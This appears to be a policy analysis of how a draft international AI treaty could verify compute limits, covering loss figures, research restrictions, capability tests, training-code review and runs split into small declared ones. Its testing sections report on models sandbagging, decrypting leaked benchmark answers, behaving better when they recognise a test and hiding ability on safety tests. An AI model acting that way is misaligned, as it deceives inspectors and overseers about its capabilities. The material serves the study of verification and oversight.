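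### What OpenAI's loss figures can and cannot show

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pre-training loss of its models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which proposes loss as a shared measure for safety standards. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, analyses the figures. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

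The chart plots loss against release date, so it can't show whether the steeper fall came from better methods, better data or simply much larger runs. It may therefore not be the kind of jump a treaty would need to catch, though it looks like one. One fairly mundane explanation, from gw (2026) in *gw's Shortform*, is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and caught up on computing. gw treats this as the default explanation but doesn't claim to have proved it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the test sample was small and that OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens partway through the series, which may distort the comparison.

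If a verifying party had a confirmed FLOP count for each model as well as its loss, it could estimate the gain in pre-training efficiency directly. It would still miss any gains made after pre-training. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in pre-training loss, although the later model is far more capable.

The same gap weakens proposals to limit loss instead of FLOP. A limit on loss would at least cover better pre-training methods, which a limit on FLOP does not. But loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, as Kaplan explains in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), so companies held to a limit on loss would have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would remain. Among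 open-weight reasoning models, capability at a fixed loss rose about half as fast as it did at the frontier of such models, with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75 percent. If the result carries over to closed models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress.

### When an improvement becomes a breach

If a treaty limits only computing, everything described so far is lawful. An engineer who watched efficiency triple in a year would have no violation to report, even though the treaty would be failing at its purpose.

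Research restrictions make some of the same work a violation, and the researchers doing it become possible witnesses. There could be many of them, since Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of the number of people relevant to frontier development.

Some teams would easily recognise a breach. A team that invents a replacement for the transformer, or a training procedure that halves the FLOP needed, knows what it has done, because measuring the saving is part of the work. If the treaty body has explained the rules to the team, any member could report the breach. Whether anyone does then depends on fear and loyalty, as with other secrets.

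Other improvements are much harder to classify. The draft restricts training methods that bring great gains in capability or efficiency, but whether a gain counts as great is a matter of degree, and Scher deliberately leaves open which research a treaty should forbid. Suppose ten employees each find a change that saves a fifth of the computing, which makes training 25 percent more efficient. If the gains multiplied fully, the ten changes would make training 9.3 times as efficient, slightly more than two years of progress at 3× a year. In practice they would probably yield less. When Gundlach and colleagues combined improvements they had tested separately, they measured a gain of 7.9 times, while multiplying the separate gains predicted 21.7 times. But a developer could make up the difference with more small changes, and each employee would still see only one of them.

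Much of the work also has a lawful purpose. The draft allows companies to keep serving existing models, and an engineer who makes a model run more efficiently may write code that also makes training more efficient. Someone may build a filter to remove false or dangerous material from a dataset, and the same filter could help select the most useful text for training. Both people could honestly tell an inspector that they were not doing restricted research. The company would commit the breach by how it later used their work, and they might never find out.

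The people best placed to notice are those who compare the company's current methods with its old ones. Davidson describes doing this by working out how many FLOP last year's methods would have needed to match the new model's performance, then dividing by the number the new methods used. Whoever makes that calculation knows *A*. There may be only a handful of such people, or fewer once AI agents run the experiments, and even they can't call the result a violation unless the treaty sets a limit on the gain.

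A numerical rule would give them something definite to report. It would be hard to write because measured progress depends on the method used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues show that progress can look exponential against one reference method and nonexistent against another. The treaty body would have to choose a reference method, a size of run and a set of tests, and expect arguments about each choice.

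Research restrictions could still achieve a lot without catching anyone. Scher guesses that making such research illegal would cut total effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, because most people and investors obey the law. Scher acknowledges that this is speculative, and it fits independent researchers and private companies better than a state that has decided to cheat. A government can protect its own staff from prosecution and pay for their work.

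### Lowering the threshold

The obvious response to rising efficiency is to lower the limit. Barnett argues that this becomes necessary once developers can train dangerous models below the limit. If efficiency rises 3× a year, the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP after two years to keep effective compute at its original level. At 60× a year, it would have to fall to 2.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

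The method breaks down at the faster rate. When the treaty begins, an undeclared cluster of sixteen H100s needs about two years to reach the prohibited level. Two years later, equivalent work would take it about 80 days at the slower rate and about five hours at the faster one. States would have to search for ever smaller groups of chips, which the draft already describes as likely to be hard to find. Barnett concludes that controls on computing would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

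The dispute over computing thresholds is older than the treaty proposals. In 2024 Sara Hooker called the thresholds shortsighted, arguing that the link between training computing and risk is unstable and that thresholds ignore what happens when a model is in use. That year Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended them as a first filter for finding models that deserve closer attention. Ansari's review of later replies suggests that the two sides have moved closer. Defenders now generally accept that thresholds need support from capability tests and monitoring after release, and even the most detailed defence of the European Union's threshold, by Erben and colleagues, leaves computing at the time of use as an open problem.

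Existing law offers only a partial model for updating a computing threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and it allows regulators to change that figure but contains no formula for doing so (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Erben and colleagues want to raise it to 10²⁶ and review it regularly. Raising the threshold makes sense for a regulator that wants to concentrate on the largest models as the whole industry grows, but a treaty meant to keep a certain level of capability out of reach would need to lower its threshold as reaching that level takes less computing.

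Lowering the treaty's computing limit on time also requires knowing how far efficiency has improved. A company that has found a tenfold gain has a strong reason to keep it secret, and published research would lag behind. The treaty's technical body could look for the gain by testing models or reading training code. The treaty could also oblige developers to declare their measured efficiency along with their FLOP. Concealing a large gain would then be a false declaration, even if the research behind it was lawful, and the few employees who measured the gain could recognise the breach.

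## Testing models and reviewing training code for unexplained gains

If a developer finds a better training method and no employee reports it, a verifying party can still look for it by testing the finished model and reviewing the training code and data. The model may score higher than expected for its declared computing, and the method itself must be somewhere in the code or data.

Scher lists 28 ways to verify restrictions on AI research, divided into four groups and ordered within each group by a rough judgement of costs and benefits. Of the twelve that apply to declared organisations, automated code review comes first and testing models for unexplained gains comes eleventh. Testing measures capability directly, but it ranks low largely because the results are hard to interpret.

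### From a declaration to an expected score

The verifying party first needs reference models of several sizes, trained with known methods, to measure how test scores rise with training compute. When a developer declares a new model, inspectors use its training FLOP count to calculate an expected score. They then test the model under fixed conditions and compare its actual score with the expected one.

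They can also use an excess to estimate *A*, the developer's training efficiency. The calculation, which Davidson describes, divides the FLOP that the reference methods would have needed for the same score by the declared FLOP. If a model with a declared 5 × 10²³ FLOP scores as well as the reference methods would at 2 × 10²⁴, *A* is 4. The developer may have found methods four times as efficient, but it may also have used more computing than it declared, or the test may have gone wrong. Scher therefore treats a surprising score as a reason to investigate further, not as definitive evidence.

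The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let the technical body require tests of any model from a declared run, mainly to learn whether the thresholds need changing. The body would not normally see models from runs below the reporting threshold.

### How accurate the forecast can be

Pre-training loss changes fairly predictably with computing power, but scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) are harder to forecast. Loss falls whenever a model gives the correct text a slightly higher probability, while a benchmark score usually depends only on whether the model's top answer is right. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites an argument by Schaeffer and colleagues that this difference is why the abilities of frontier models have been so difficult to predict. On a hard test, small models may all score close to zero, leaving no trend from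 which to forecast larger models' scores.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, measured the errors and found a way to reduce them. They used Delphi, a series of models that share a training method but differ in computing, from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. The task was to predict the largest model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP. The largest model got 25.9 percent right. A conventional forecast was 13 percentage points too low, and adding models of up to 10²² FLOP reduced the error only to 12 points. Under a treaty, this honest model would have scored twice what inspectors expected.

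The remedy is to give the models hints, such as part of a worked solution. Small models then begin to solve some problems, accuracy rises smoothly as the hints grow, and a larger hint has much the same effect as more training. The researchers fit all the results with one S-shaped curve. Without the floor and ceiling they add to it, the predicted accuracy is

σ(β₁ log₁₀ *C* + β₂*H* + β₃)

Here σ is the S-shaped function, *C* is the training FLOP, *H* is the size of the hint, and the β terms are constants fitted to the small models. Setting *H* to zero gives the forecast for the original test. With hints from a stronger model that had seen the solutions, the forecast for the largest Delphi model was accurate to within 3 points. Across all the model families and benchmarks in the study, the median error fell from 21 points to 4.3.

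A verifying party could easily do this, since sixteen H100s at the speed the draft assumes would train a 10²⁰ FLOP model in under two hours. Whether the forecasts would be good enough depends on how steeply scores rise with computing. If scores rise by 20 points for each tenfold increase, roughly as the Delphi models' did between 10²² and 10²³ FLOP, a year of progress at 3× would add about 9.5 points. That is more than twice the median error of the hinted forecasts, though half of those forecasts have larger errors. With a typical error of 21 points, more than two years of progress could pass unnoticed. A single change that made training 25 percent more efficient would add about 2 points, too little for either kind of forecast to detect.

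Delphi is also a favourable case because its models share their data and methods. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) gives more support to conventional forecasts, reporting that a simple formula predicts benchmark accuracy from training FLOP. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) states that such formulas often work under controlled conditions, but that post-training can change scores substantially without any change in pre-training compute. It estimates the upper edge of the scores that models reach after post-training for a given amount of pre-training compute. This estimate would suit a treaty better than an average, because a model well above the edge would stand out even from the best known work.

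To detect a new method, inspectors need a reference forecast made with the methods known when the treaty began. If they train their small models with the code and data the developer has just declared, any new method in that code will raise the forecast as well, and no excess will appear. A forecast from the declared code can instead help check the declaration. If the finished model beats that forecast by a wide margin, and the test is sound, something other than the declared code, data and computing probably went into the model.

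### Leaked answers and hidden ability

Some unexplained gains come from problems with the test, such as leaked answers. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes how answers to a test of web research leaked online through academic papers, blog posts and code repositories. In some cases the model recognised the test and decrypted its answers. Under a treaty, leaked answers could make an honest developer appear to have found a better method, and a dishonest developer could blame leaks for gains that came from a violation. The technical body could write new problems, keep them secret and search the declared training data for copies of them.

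Other errors hide a gain. Evaluators have to draw out a model's best performance with good prompts, tools, repeated attempts or a little extra training, a process called elicitation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that evaluators may lack the access or resources to do this well, and that the best techniques may still be undiscovered. The comparison is fair only if the reference models get the same tools and number of attempts. The tests must also cover the right abilities. Baker and colleagues point out that even a verified score below a limit doesn't show that the limit addresses the danger.

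A developer or a model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Companies normally want high scores, but a company hiding a better method would want a score that matched the computing it had declared. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained five models, some of which sandbagged under certain conditions, and a second team tried to identify which ones did. Prompting did not reliably bring out the hidden ability. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task did so consistently, but it sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so improvement alone did not prove sandbagging.

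These false positives matter less for a treaty than for someone trying to catch a deceptive model, because the technical body needs to know how good the model can be, whatever the reason for its first score. It could give every model, including the reference models, the same brief training and compare the results. This would require permission to modify a copy of the weights, which is much more access than asking the model questions. Results from five models built for an exercise also can't show how well the method would work against a state that had prepared for it.

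### Models that recognise a test

Models are getting better at recognising when someone is testing them. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to judge whether each of 746 transcripts came from a test or from real use. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the three families of closed models. Small differences between models' scores may mean little, because about 11 percent of the variation in ratings of the real transcripts depended on which model had written them.

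Chinese models seem to have gone from almost no test awareness to near the American level within a few months, according to Chow (2026) in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*. The finding came from Neo Research and covered models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to Constantin (2026) in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. Both main parties to a treaty would therefore have to deal with test awareness in their models.

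When Anthropic audited Claude Mythos 5.2, it found internal signs of test awareness connected to a concrete choice by the model in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. A model could also recognise a test and still behave as usual. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) takes these figures from the company's safety report and objects that the report gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect.

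peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a large effect in a related model, Claude Fable 5.2. One added line, telling the model that it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour, cut its rate of cheating on a trap task from 34 to 7 percent. The same line reduced the older Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 percent. peralice calls the result very tentative, since the work took a couple of days and the comparison used one task.

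*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled safety-related decisions in tests and in similar real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured changed the results substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects. This could matter for a treaty because a capable model might well guess what an inspector's test measures.

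However, these experiments concern how models behave, while a treaty test would measure what they can do. According to a forum post by Brazilek and Ornament (2026), *Plan B for Alignment*, recent results show models hiding ability on tests that seem to be about safety and performing better on tests that seem to be about capability. Those results would be closer to the treaty case, but the post only summarises someone else's work. Capability tests, such as lists of mathematics problems, are hard to disguise, so a verifying party should probably assume that the model recognises them all and rely on brief training to bring out hidden ability.

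### Whether inspectors have the right model

A developer could also hand over a weaker model. Inspectors must therefore confirm that the model they test came from the declared run and is the one the developer uses. To confirm where it came from, they would have to repeat part of the training and check that the weights match.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes comparing hashes to confirm that the tested model is the one in use. A hash is a short code calculated from the weights and software, and in practice any change to either produces a different hash. A protected area of the chip (a trusted execution environment) would calculate and sign the hash during the test and again in everyday use. Matching hashes would show that the same model ran both times, without revealing its weights. In late 2024, the paper described the problem as solved in principle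 but the technology as one to four years from being ready. Nvidia's version then worked on only one chip at a time, and existing chips had not had enough real-world testing to be trusted to withstand a capable state.

Developers often modify a model between testing and release, so requiring identical hashes may be too strict. A secure record of every change could show that the released model differs only slightly from the tested one. Inspectors could also watch the developer run the tests, or repeat them later through the public service and compare the scores.

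Repeating tests through a public service can mislead even when nobody is cheating. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, when the testing firm Artificial Analysis evaluated Claude Fable 5, an older model answered about 8 percent of the tasks, mostly because of Anthropic's restrictions on science questions. The firm included those answers, so its score reflected both models. Another firm, Vals AI, published two sets of scores, one including the older model's answers and one counting every refusal as a failure.

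Outsiders could not test Claude Mythos 5 because Anthropic had not released it to the public. A treaty could require early access to unreleased models, but Scher acknowledges that testing can't work when the whole project is secret. Intelligence agencies might notice a much more capable model from its effects on an economy or a military. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that these agencies may struggle to detect one used for AI research or cyber operations, and a state that broke the treaty might want it for those purposes.

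### Approving the methods before a run

Reading the training code avoids many of these problems, because inspectors can look for the method itself instead of inferring it from a score. They can compare the code with the draft's list of approved techniques, which applies to runs above the reporting threshold. The draft defines methods broadly, to include a model's architecture, the optimiser, the selection and generation of data, the training algorithm, and how developers spread the work over many chips. The definition excludes anything that doesn't change the weights, such as prompting, so inspectors could find gains of that kind only by testing.

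The list also makes breaches easier to recognise, because an inspector only has to check whether a technique is on it, not judge how large a gain is. If the technique is not listed, the inspector can refuse the run or require changes, and under the draft a new method would count as evidence that somebody had done restricted research. During the run, the developer could make only small changes that the technical body had approved in advance, and would have to report each one.

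This works best for techniques that have a name. Inspectors can find a new optimiser in the code fairly easily. They would have more trouble with a better filter for choosing web pages, because the list would presumably allow data selection as a routine technique, and the gain comes from doing it well. That could be a serious gap, since Patel and Han found that newer data contributed more to recent progress than newer training recipes did. Scher suggests limiting how much AI-generated data a developer may use, which models may generate it, or which subjects it may cover, but concedes that it may be hard to define which data improvements are forbidden. Methods for proving which data went into a model also need more research.

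### How a large run exposes research done elsewhere

Suppose a team develops a better architecture on a small undeclared cluster. To build a large model quickly, the team needs far more chips, and if the treaty is working, nearly all large clusters are declared and monitored. When the team submits its training run for approval, the code will contain the new architecture.

Scher considers this kind of review especially valuable and ranks it first among the methods for declared chips. Inspectors need only compare the submitted code with known methods, without knowing who did the research, or where or when. The review should work particularly well for detecting the inventions that Gundlach and colleagues found most important, which give a larger advantage in larger training runs.

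But the review covers only monitored chips. A state with a hidden data centre could do the research and training there, and inspectors would never receive the code. Scher calls secret data centres the hardest part of verifying research restrictions. Even at a declared site, inspectors have to confirm that the chips run the approved code.

### Watching the research itself

A developer may spend years improving a new method before using it in a large training run. Scher also proposes ways to find restricted research earlier, inside organisations that declare themselves or already have the necessary skills.

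| Method | What inspectors could see | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Automated code review | New methods in code, experiment logs and documents | Files that never reach the reviewing system |
| Resident auditors | Daily work and conversations on site | Work done elsewhere, or too technical for the auditor |
| Pre-registered research plans | Forbidden projects before they start | Projects that nobody registers, and unexpected results |
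| Records on request | Meeting notes, code changes and use of chips | Anything left out of the records |
| Review before publication | Restricted results that researchers want to publish | Results that they keep secret |

In automated code review, an AI system would screen all of an organisation's code and report only findings relevant to compliance, such as a new training algorithm. It could compare hundreds of small changes that no single employee sees together. Similar tools already exist, but they mostly look for bugs and security flaws. Outside inspectors would have to confirm that every required review took place. They would also have to know that the system was skilled enough, that nobody could trick it into approving forbidden code, and that it was not trying to sabotage the checks.

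Pre-registration would require researchers to submit their plans before starting work, as they do for clinical trials. Its main purpose is to prevent accidental violations, but it also makes deliberate ones harder to excuse. If forbidden work takes place, either the authorities wrongly approved the plan or somebody evaded registration, which would be a flagrant breach. Pre-registration could also create witnesses, because an employee who can't judge whether a project is restricted may still notice that it differs from the registered plan. Scher warns, though, that it is inherently hard to predict what research will lead to.

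The draft would place auditors from the United States and China in selected high-risk organisations, including former AI developers. The main precedent is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants since 1978 and now has two at each commercial plant. Auditors' careers don't depend on the company, so they have one less reason than employees to stay silent. But the nuclear inspectors work in their own country, on equipment whose safe operation is well understood. An AI auditor would have to recognise an important new idea among hundreds of experiments, and the company would have strong reasons not to point it out.

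### Protecting trade secrets

These checks would reveal a company's most valuable knowledge to officials from a rival state. The draft therefore requires supervision and a log whenever the technical body's staff examine training data, and it forbids inspectors from removing data or storage devices. A state could not obtain another state's model through the tests, and might receive only a summary of the results.

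Such rules protect weights and datasets better than methods. Scher notes that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge, and an inspector could remember one. Another article of the draft weakens the protection further by requiring the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives, including declarations, without filtering. Read literally, this would include the training code that developers have to submit. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their proposal.

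Automated review could reveal less of the code, because inspectors would learn whether it contains a forbidden method without reading it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that two states could jointly build an AI system to test and fine-tune each other's models, if they could make one that both trusted. A trusted execution environment could run only software that both sides had approved, which would keep the weights from the evaluators and the test questions from the developer. The questions would then also be less likely to leak into later training data.

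Under the approved list, a company that had an unpublished method before the treaty would have to disclose it to the technical body to keep using it above the reporting threshold. If the body then published the method, every rival could use it. If the body kept it confidential, inspectors would need a different list for each company, and other states would have to trust that the secret methods predated the treaty.

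## Large training runs divided into small declared ones

Under the draft treaty, inspectors approve training runs one at a time. They could check the code, data and FLOP of every run, find nothing wrong, and still let through a model with far more training than the treaty allows, because a limit on each run does not cap the number of runs one model may go through.

### Twelve true declarations

Training doesn't have to happen in one go. Developers regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and whatever the optimiser needs to continue. Long runs often stop and restart from checkpoints because chips fail. If the developer restores everything and feeds in the same data in the same order, the model ends up roughly where it would have been without the interruption. Whether this counts as one run or two depends largely on how the developer records it. The distinction between pre-training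 and later fine-tuning is not much clearer. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, point out that both use the same basic operations and differ only in the amount of training, the type of data and the effects.

Suppose a company has a model that predates the treaty. Any further training counts as post-training, which the draft limits to 10²³ FLOP. The company declares a continuation of 9 × 10²² FLOP, and inspectors approve it. A month later it declares another continuation of the same size, starting from the result of the first. After a year it has declared twelve:

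12 × 9 × 10²² = 1.08 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Each run is 10 percent below the post-training limit, but the twelve runs together total almost eleven times that limit. The twelfth run also brings the total above 10²⁴, the draft's limit for training a new model. All twelve declarations are true, and if inspectors repeated every calculation on their own machines, the results would match.

The company may not have planned this. Developers update their models for ordinary reasons, such as adding recent data, fixing weaknesses or supporting another language, and a firm that did so monthly could reach the same total.

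The twelve runs might not even break the draft treaty. Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters, including pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A lawyer could argue that twelve planned continuations are a single process, since the definition doesn't specify when a process ends. But the draft also defines post-training as a training run carried out after pre-training, which implies that each new stage is a separate run. Its articles on training, chips and research contain no clause that adds successive runs together.

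The draft forbids states from splitting up or reassigning chips to escape the limit on clusters, and its restricted research includes training methods "specifically optimized to evade the computational thresholds". Neither provision covers continuing to train a model in the usual way.

The technical body would have a good chance of noticing the split. Each of the twelve runs is large enough to need approval, and the submitted code would show that the run began from an existing checkpoint. An inspector could then refuse it. But the body would have to think to add up the runs' compute, and the company could reply that it had followed the rules. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no report, so a total based on the declarations alone could be too low.

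Better methods of adding up declared runs would not solve the separate problem of training spread over many undeclared sites. Barnett counts such training among the main ways of producing a dangerous model on small unmonitored clusters.

### Who might see the total

A team that runs one continuation sees only a permitted job, which would take about 25 hours on 1,000 H100s at the speed the draft assumes. The team might know that its starting checkpoint came from another group, but this is normal in a large company, and the checkpoint doesn't show how much of the limit earlier teams have used.

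A few people would find it hard to miss how much computing the smaller runs add up to. Somebody plans the sequence and decides what each stage should add. Whoever allocates chips sees repeated requests for time from the same project, and whoever keeps the model files can trace each version to the one before. The EU's AI Act relies on this kind of knowledge. According to one of its recitals, the explanatory notes that open a European law, large training runs need considerable planning and an advance allocation of computing, so a developer can know before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold.

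Employees who know that a large training run was divided still can't report a breach if the rule applies only to single runs. A planner who keeps a spreadsheet of twelve such runs has a record of lawful work. If the rule covered the total across runs, the company would have to declare that total, and the planner would know whether it was correct. Someone could then witness a violation, though there might be only three possible witnesses, and the planner would probably have taken part in the decision to divide the run.

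The teams may also be less separate than in the example. Companies usually let the same specialists work on successive versions of a model, because they know its quirks. Anyone who worked on two of the continuations could add them up. To hide the total from its staff, a company would have to organise the work unusually, which could itself attract attention.

### How existing rules add up computing

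European regulators have dealt with this problem in more detail than the draft treaty. The AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP applies to the cumulative computing used for training. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count it. They start the count at a model's large pre-training run and treat everything the developer later does to it, or pays somebody else to do, as part of the same model. The twelve continuations and the original training would therefore count toward one total.

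The developer must estimate the total before the large run starts. If the estimate is below the threshold, the developer must keep tracking its computing for as long as the model exists, and notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. In effect, the company has to give somebody the job of knowing the total. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026, and its AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns that the Act may also cover models that a company never releases to the public.

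The guidelines are not binding, and they let developers choose their own estimation method, provided they believe the result is accurate to within 30 percent of the figure they report. With that much tolerance, a company could in good faith report 9 × 10²³ FLOP for the twelve continuations even though the true total is above 10²⁴. This matters little in Europe, where crossing the threshold brings extra duties. A treaty that bans training above a certain total would need a much smaller margin, or a limit set low enough to allow for the error.

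The European rules become weaker when a second company takes over the model. The Commission did not want everyone who adapts a model to inherit all the original developer's obligations, so as a rough test, another firm becomes responsible for the modified model only if its modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Suppose one firm trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and an unconnected firm adds 2.5 × 10²⁴, bringing the total to 1.05 × 10²⁵, above the threshold. The second firm has added only 31 percent of the original computing, and its work doesn't count toward the first firm's total, so on the rough test neither would have to notify the Commission. The Commission can still designate a model as a systemic risk on other grounds. The guidelines also don't specify whether several modifications by the same outside firm should be added together.

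California has already closed a gap of this kind. SB 1047, a 2024 bill, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. As Pistillo and Villalobos explain, it counted later fine-tuning only if the starting model was already above that threshold, so a developer could have started below it and fine-tuned past it. The governor vetoed the bill. Its successor, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It keeps the threshold but counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. It does not specify how to treat distillation, synthetic data or work shared among several firms.

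| What happens to the model | Draft treaty | EU guidelines | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its developer trains it further | Each run counts separately | Added to the total | Added to the total |
| Another firm trains it further | Each run counts separately | Other firm responsible if it uses over a third of the original computing | Not clearly settled |
| A new model learns from its outputs (distillation) | Old model's training left out | Old model's training left out | No specific rule |
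| It learns from text that AI generated | Computing for the text probably left out | Included unless the text is public | No specific rule |
| Its weights are merged with another model's | No rule for adding the two | Training behind both sets of weights included | No specific rule |
| Several firms develop it together | Each run counts separately | Usually the coordinator is responsible for the model | No specific rule |

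Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15 percent of the original computing, whether in one instalment or several. They set a threshold because most fine-tuning is trivial, typically taking less than 1 percent of the computing used in pre-training. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone. The 15 percent figure comes from a published rule relating a model's loss to its training, under which 14.4 percent more computing lowers the loss by about 2 percent, roughly the smallest improvement one can reliably distinguish from noise.

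The words "or several" are essential because each continuation can be small on its own. If the company in the example had started from a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, each continuation would add only 3 percent. The total added would pass 15 percent with the sixth continuation and reach 36 percent with the twelfth.

A percentage limit would work less well in the treaty than in domestic law, because 15 percent of DeepSeek-V3's training compute is 4.5 × 10²³ FLOP, more than four times the draft's limit on post-training. The treaty could instead keep its fixed limit and apply it to the total compute used for post-training since the agreement began. The company in the example would then have to stop before its second continuation, which would bring the total to 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

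The drawback is that a heavily used old model would eventually run out of permitted training. Ten updates of 10²² FLOP would use up the whole allowance, even if ten unconnected hospitals or software firms made them one after another. Pistillo and Villalobos argue that their rule would affect only large organisations, because 15 percent of a 10²⁶ FLOP run costs about $15 million. At the treaty's scale, a hundred times smaller, the same share would cost about $150,000. Many more organisations can afford that, so a treaty would probably need exemptions for narrow uses. The draft already allows the technical body to grant some for medicine and self-driving vehicles.

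### Distillation, synthetic data and merged models

Adding up the compute used in successive training runs is simple when each run starts from the previous run's weights, but deciding what to count is harder when one model helps to make another without passing on its weights.

In distillation, a new model, the student, learns from the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. The student can become more capable than other models trained with the same amount of computing, because it also benefits from the computing used to train the teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos cite an experiment in which the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 percent less computing, and other cases in which the student was up to ten times smaller than its teacher. They recommend that regulators assume distillation reduces the computing needed by a factor of up to ten. A student trained with 2 × 10²³ FLOP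 could then count as 2 × 10²⁴, twice the draft's limit.

That correction is crude, because a saving of 60 percent means the student's computing went 2.5 times as far as usual, and multiplying by ten would overstate the effect fourfold. Adding the teacher's whole training to the student's total would be even cruder, since a student that learned one narrow skill from a huge model would be counted as having used all of that model's FLOP. The Commission's decision to leave the teacher out is understandable, because it can examine the student separately. Leaving the teacher out is more worrying under a treaty, because old models above the treaty's limits would stay in use and could serve as teachers.

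The Commission counts the computing used to produce private synthetic data, meaning training material generated by AI. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, the computing for all 100 goes into the total. Generating text takes roughly a third as much arithmetic per token as training a model of the same size on it. A developer that keeps one token in ten therefore uses about 3.3 times as much computing to generate the data as to train on it, which brings the total to about 4.3 times the training figure alone.

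Publicly accessible synthetic data is exempt because it may be impossible to distinguish from other data on the internet. This exemption is awkward for a treaty, since a developer could lower its compute total by publishing its data. Counting private data is also difficult in practice. One dataset may feed several models, and each may use only part of it, so somebody has to decide how to allocate the FLOP used to generate it.

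Developers can also merge two models by averaging their weights, which takes almost no computing. The draft's definition of a training run covers processes that optimise parameters by a search or learning method, and plain averaging arguably isn't one. Two teams could each train a copy of a model up to the limit and merge the results, and no single declared run would show all the training behind the final model. Merging doesn't always work as well as one longer run, but the Commission still requires developers to include the training behind all the weights they combine.

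When several firms build a model together, the Commission usually treats the coordinator as responsible, although it decides case by case. The firms' own records may be too scattered to show the total computing used. Ansari notes that cloud companies already log which chips a customer uses and for how long, but each company sees only its own customers, and nobody combines the records or adds the work done on privately owned machines. The same paper includes a proposal for cloud companies to keep a running count of each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a regulatory threshold. A customer using three providers could still appear small to each of them. The treaty's technical body would be better placed to detect this, because every developer in every member state would report to it.

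### A family tree for every model

To apply a rule on totals, the technical body needs to know which runs belong together. It could keep a register of model lineage, which would record the earlier models, data and training runs that each model came from. Each entry would list each parent model, the checkpoints at the start and end of the run, the FLOP used, the source of any synthetic data, and any teacher model.

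Hashes, the short codes that identify a file exactly, would link the entries. In the example, the hash of the file that the first continuation ends with should match the hash of the file that the second starts from. Inspectors could follow the matching codes back through all twelve runs without seeing any weights.

The total for a model is then the computing of every run in its ancestry:

*T* = *C*₁ + *C*₂ + … + *C*ₙ

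Each training run should count only once toward a model's total, which matters when models are merged. Suppose two teams start from the same new model, trained with 8 × 10²³ FLOP, and each adds 9 × 10²² FLOP before they merge their versions. The correct total is 9.8 × 10²³ FLOP, just below the draft's limit for a new model. Adding the two versions' totals would count the shared starting model twice and give 1.78 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the developer would seem to have broken the treaty.

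Models from before the agreement need different treatment because their developers may never have published the FLOP used in training, and some have thousands of poorly documented descendants. The register could list each of these older models with a starting total of zero and add only later training, which is consistent with the draft's separate limit on post-training. Student models, which are trained on the outputs of a teacher model, are harder to handle. The register can record the teacher, but the treaty still has to settle how much of the teacher's compute, if any, to add to the student's total.

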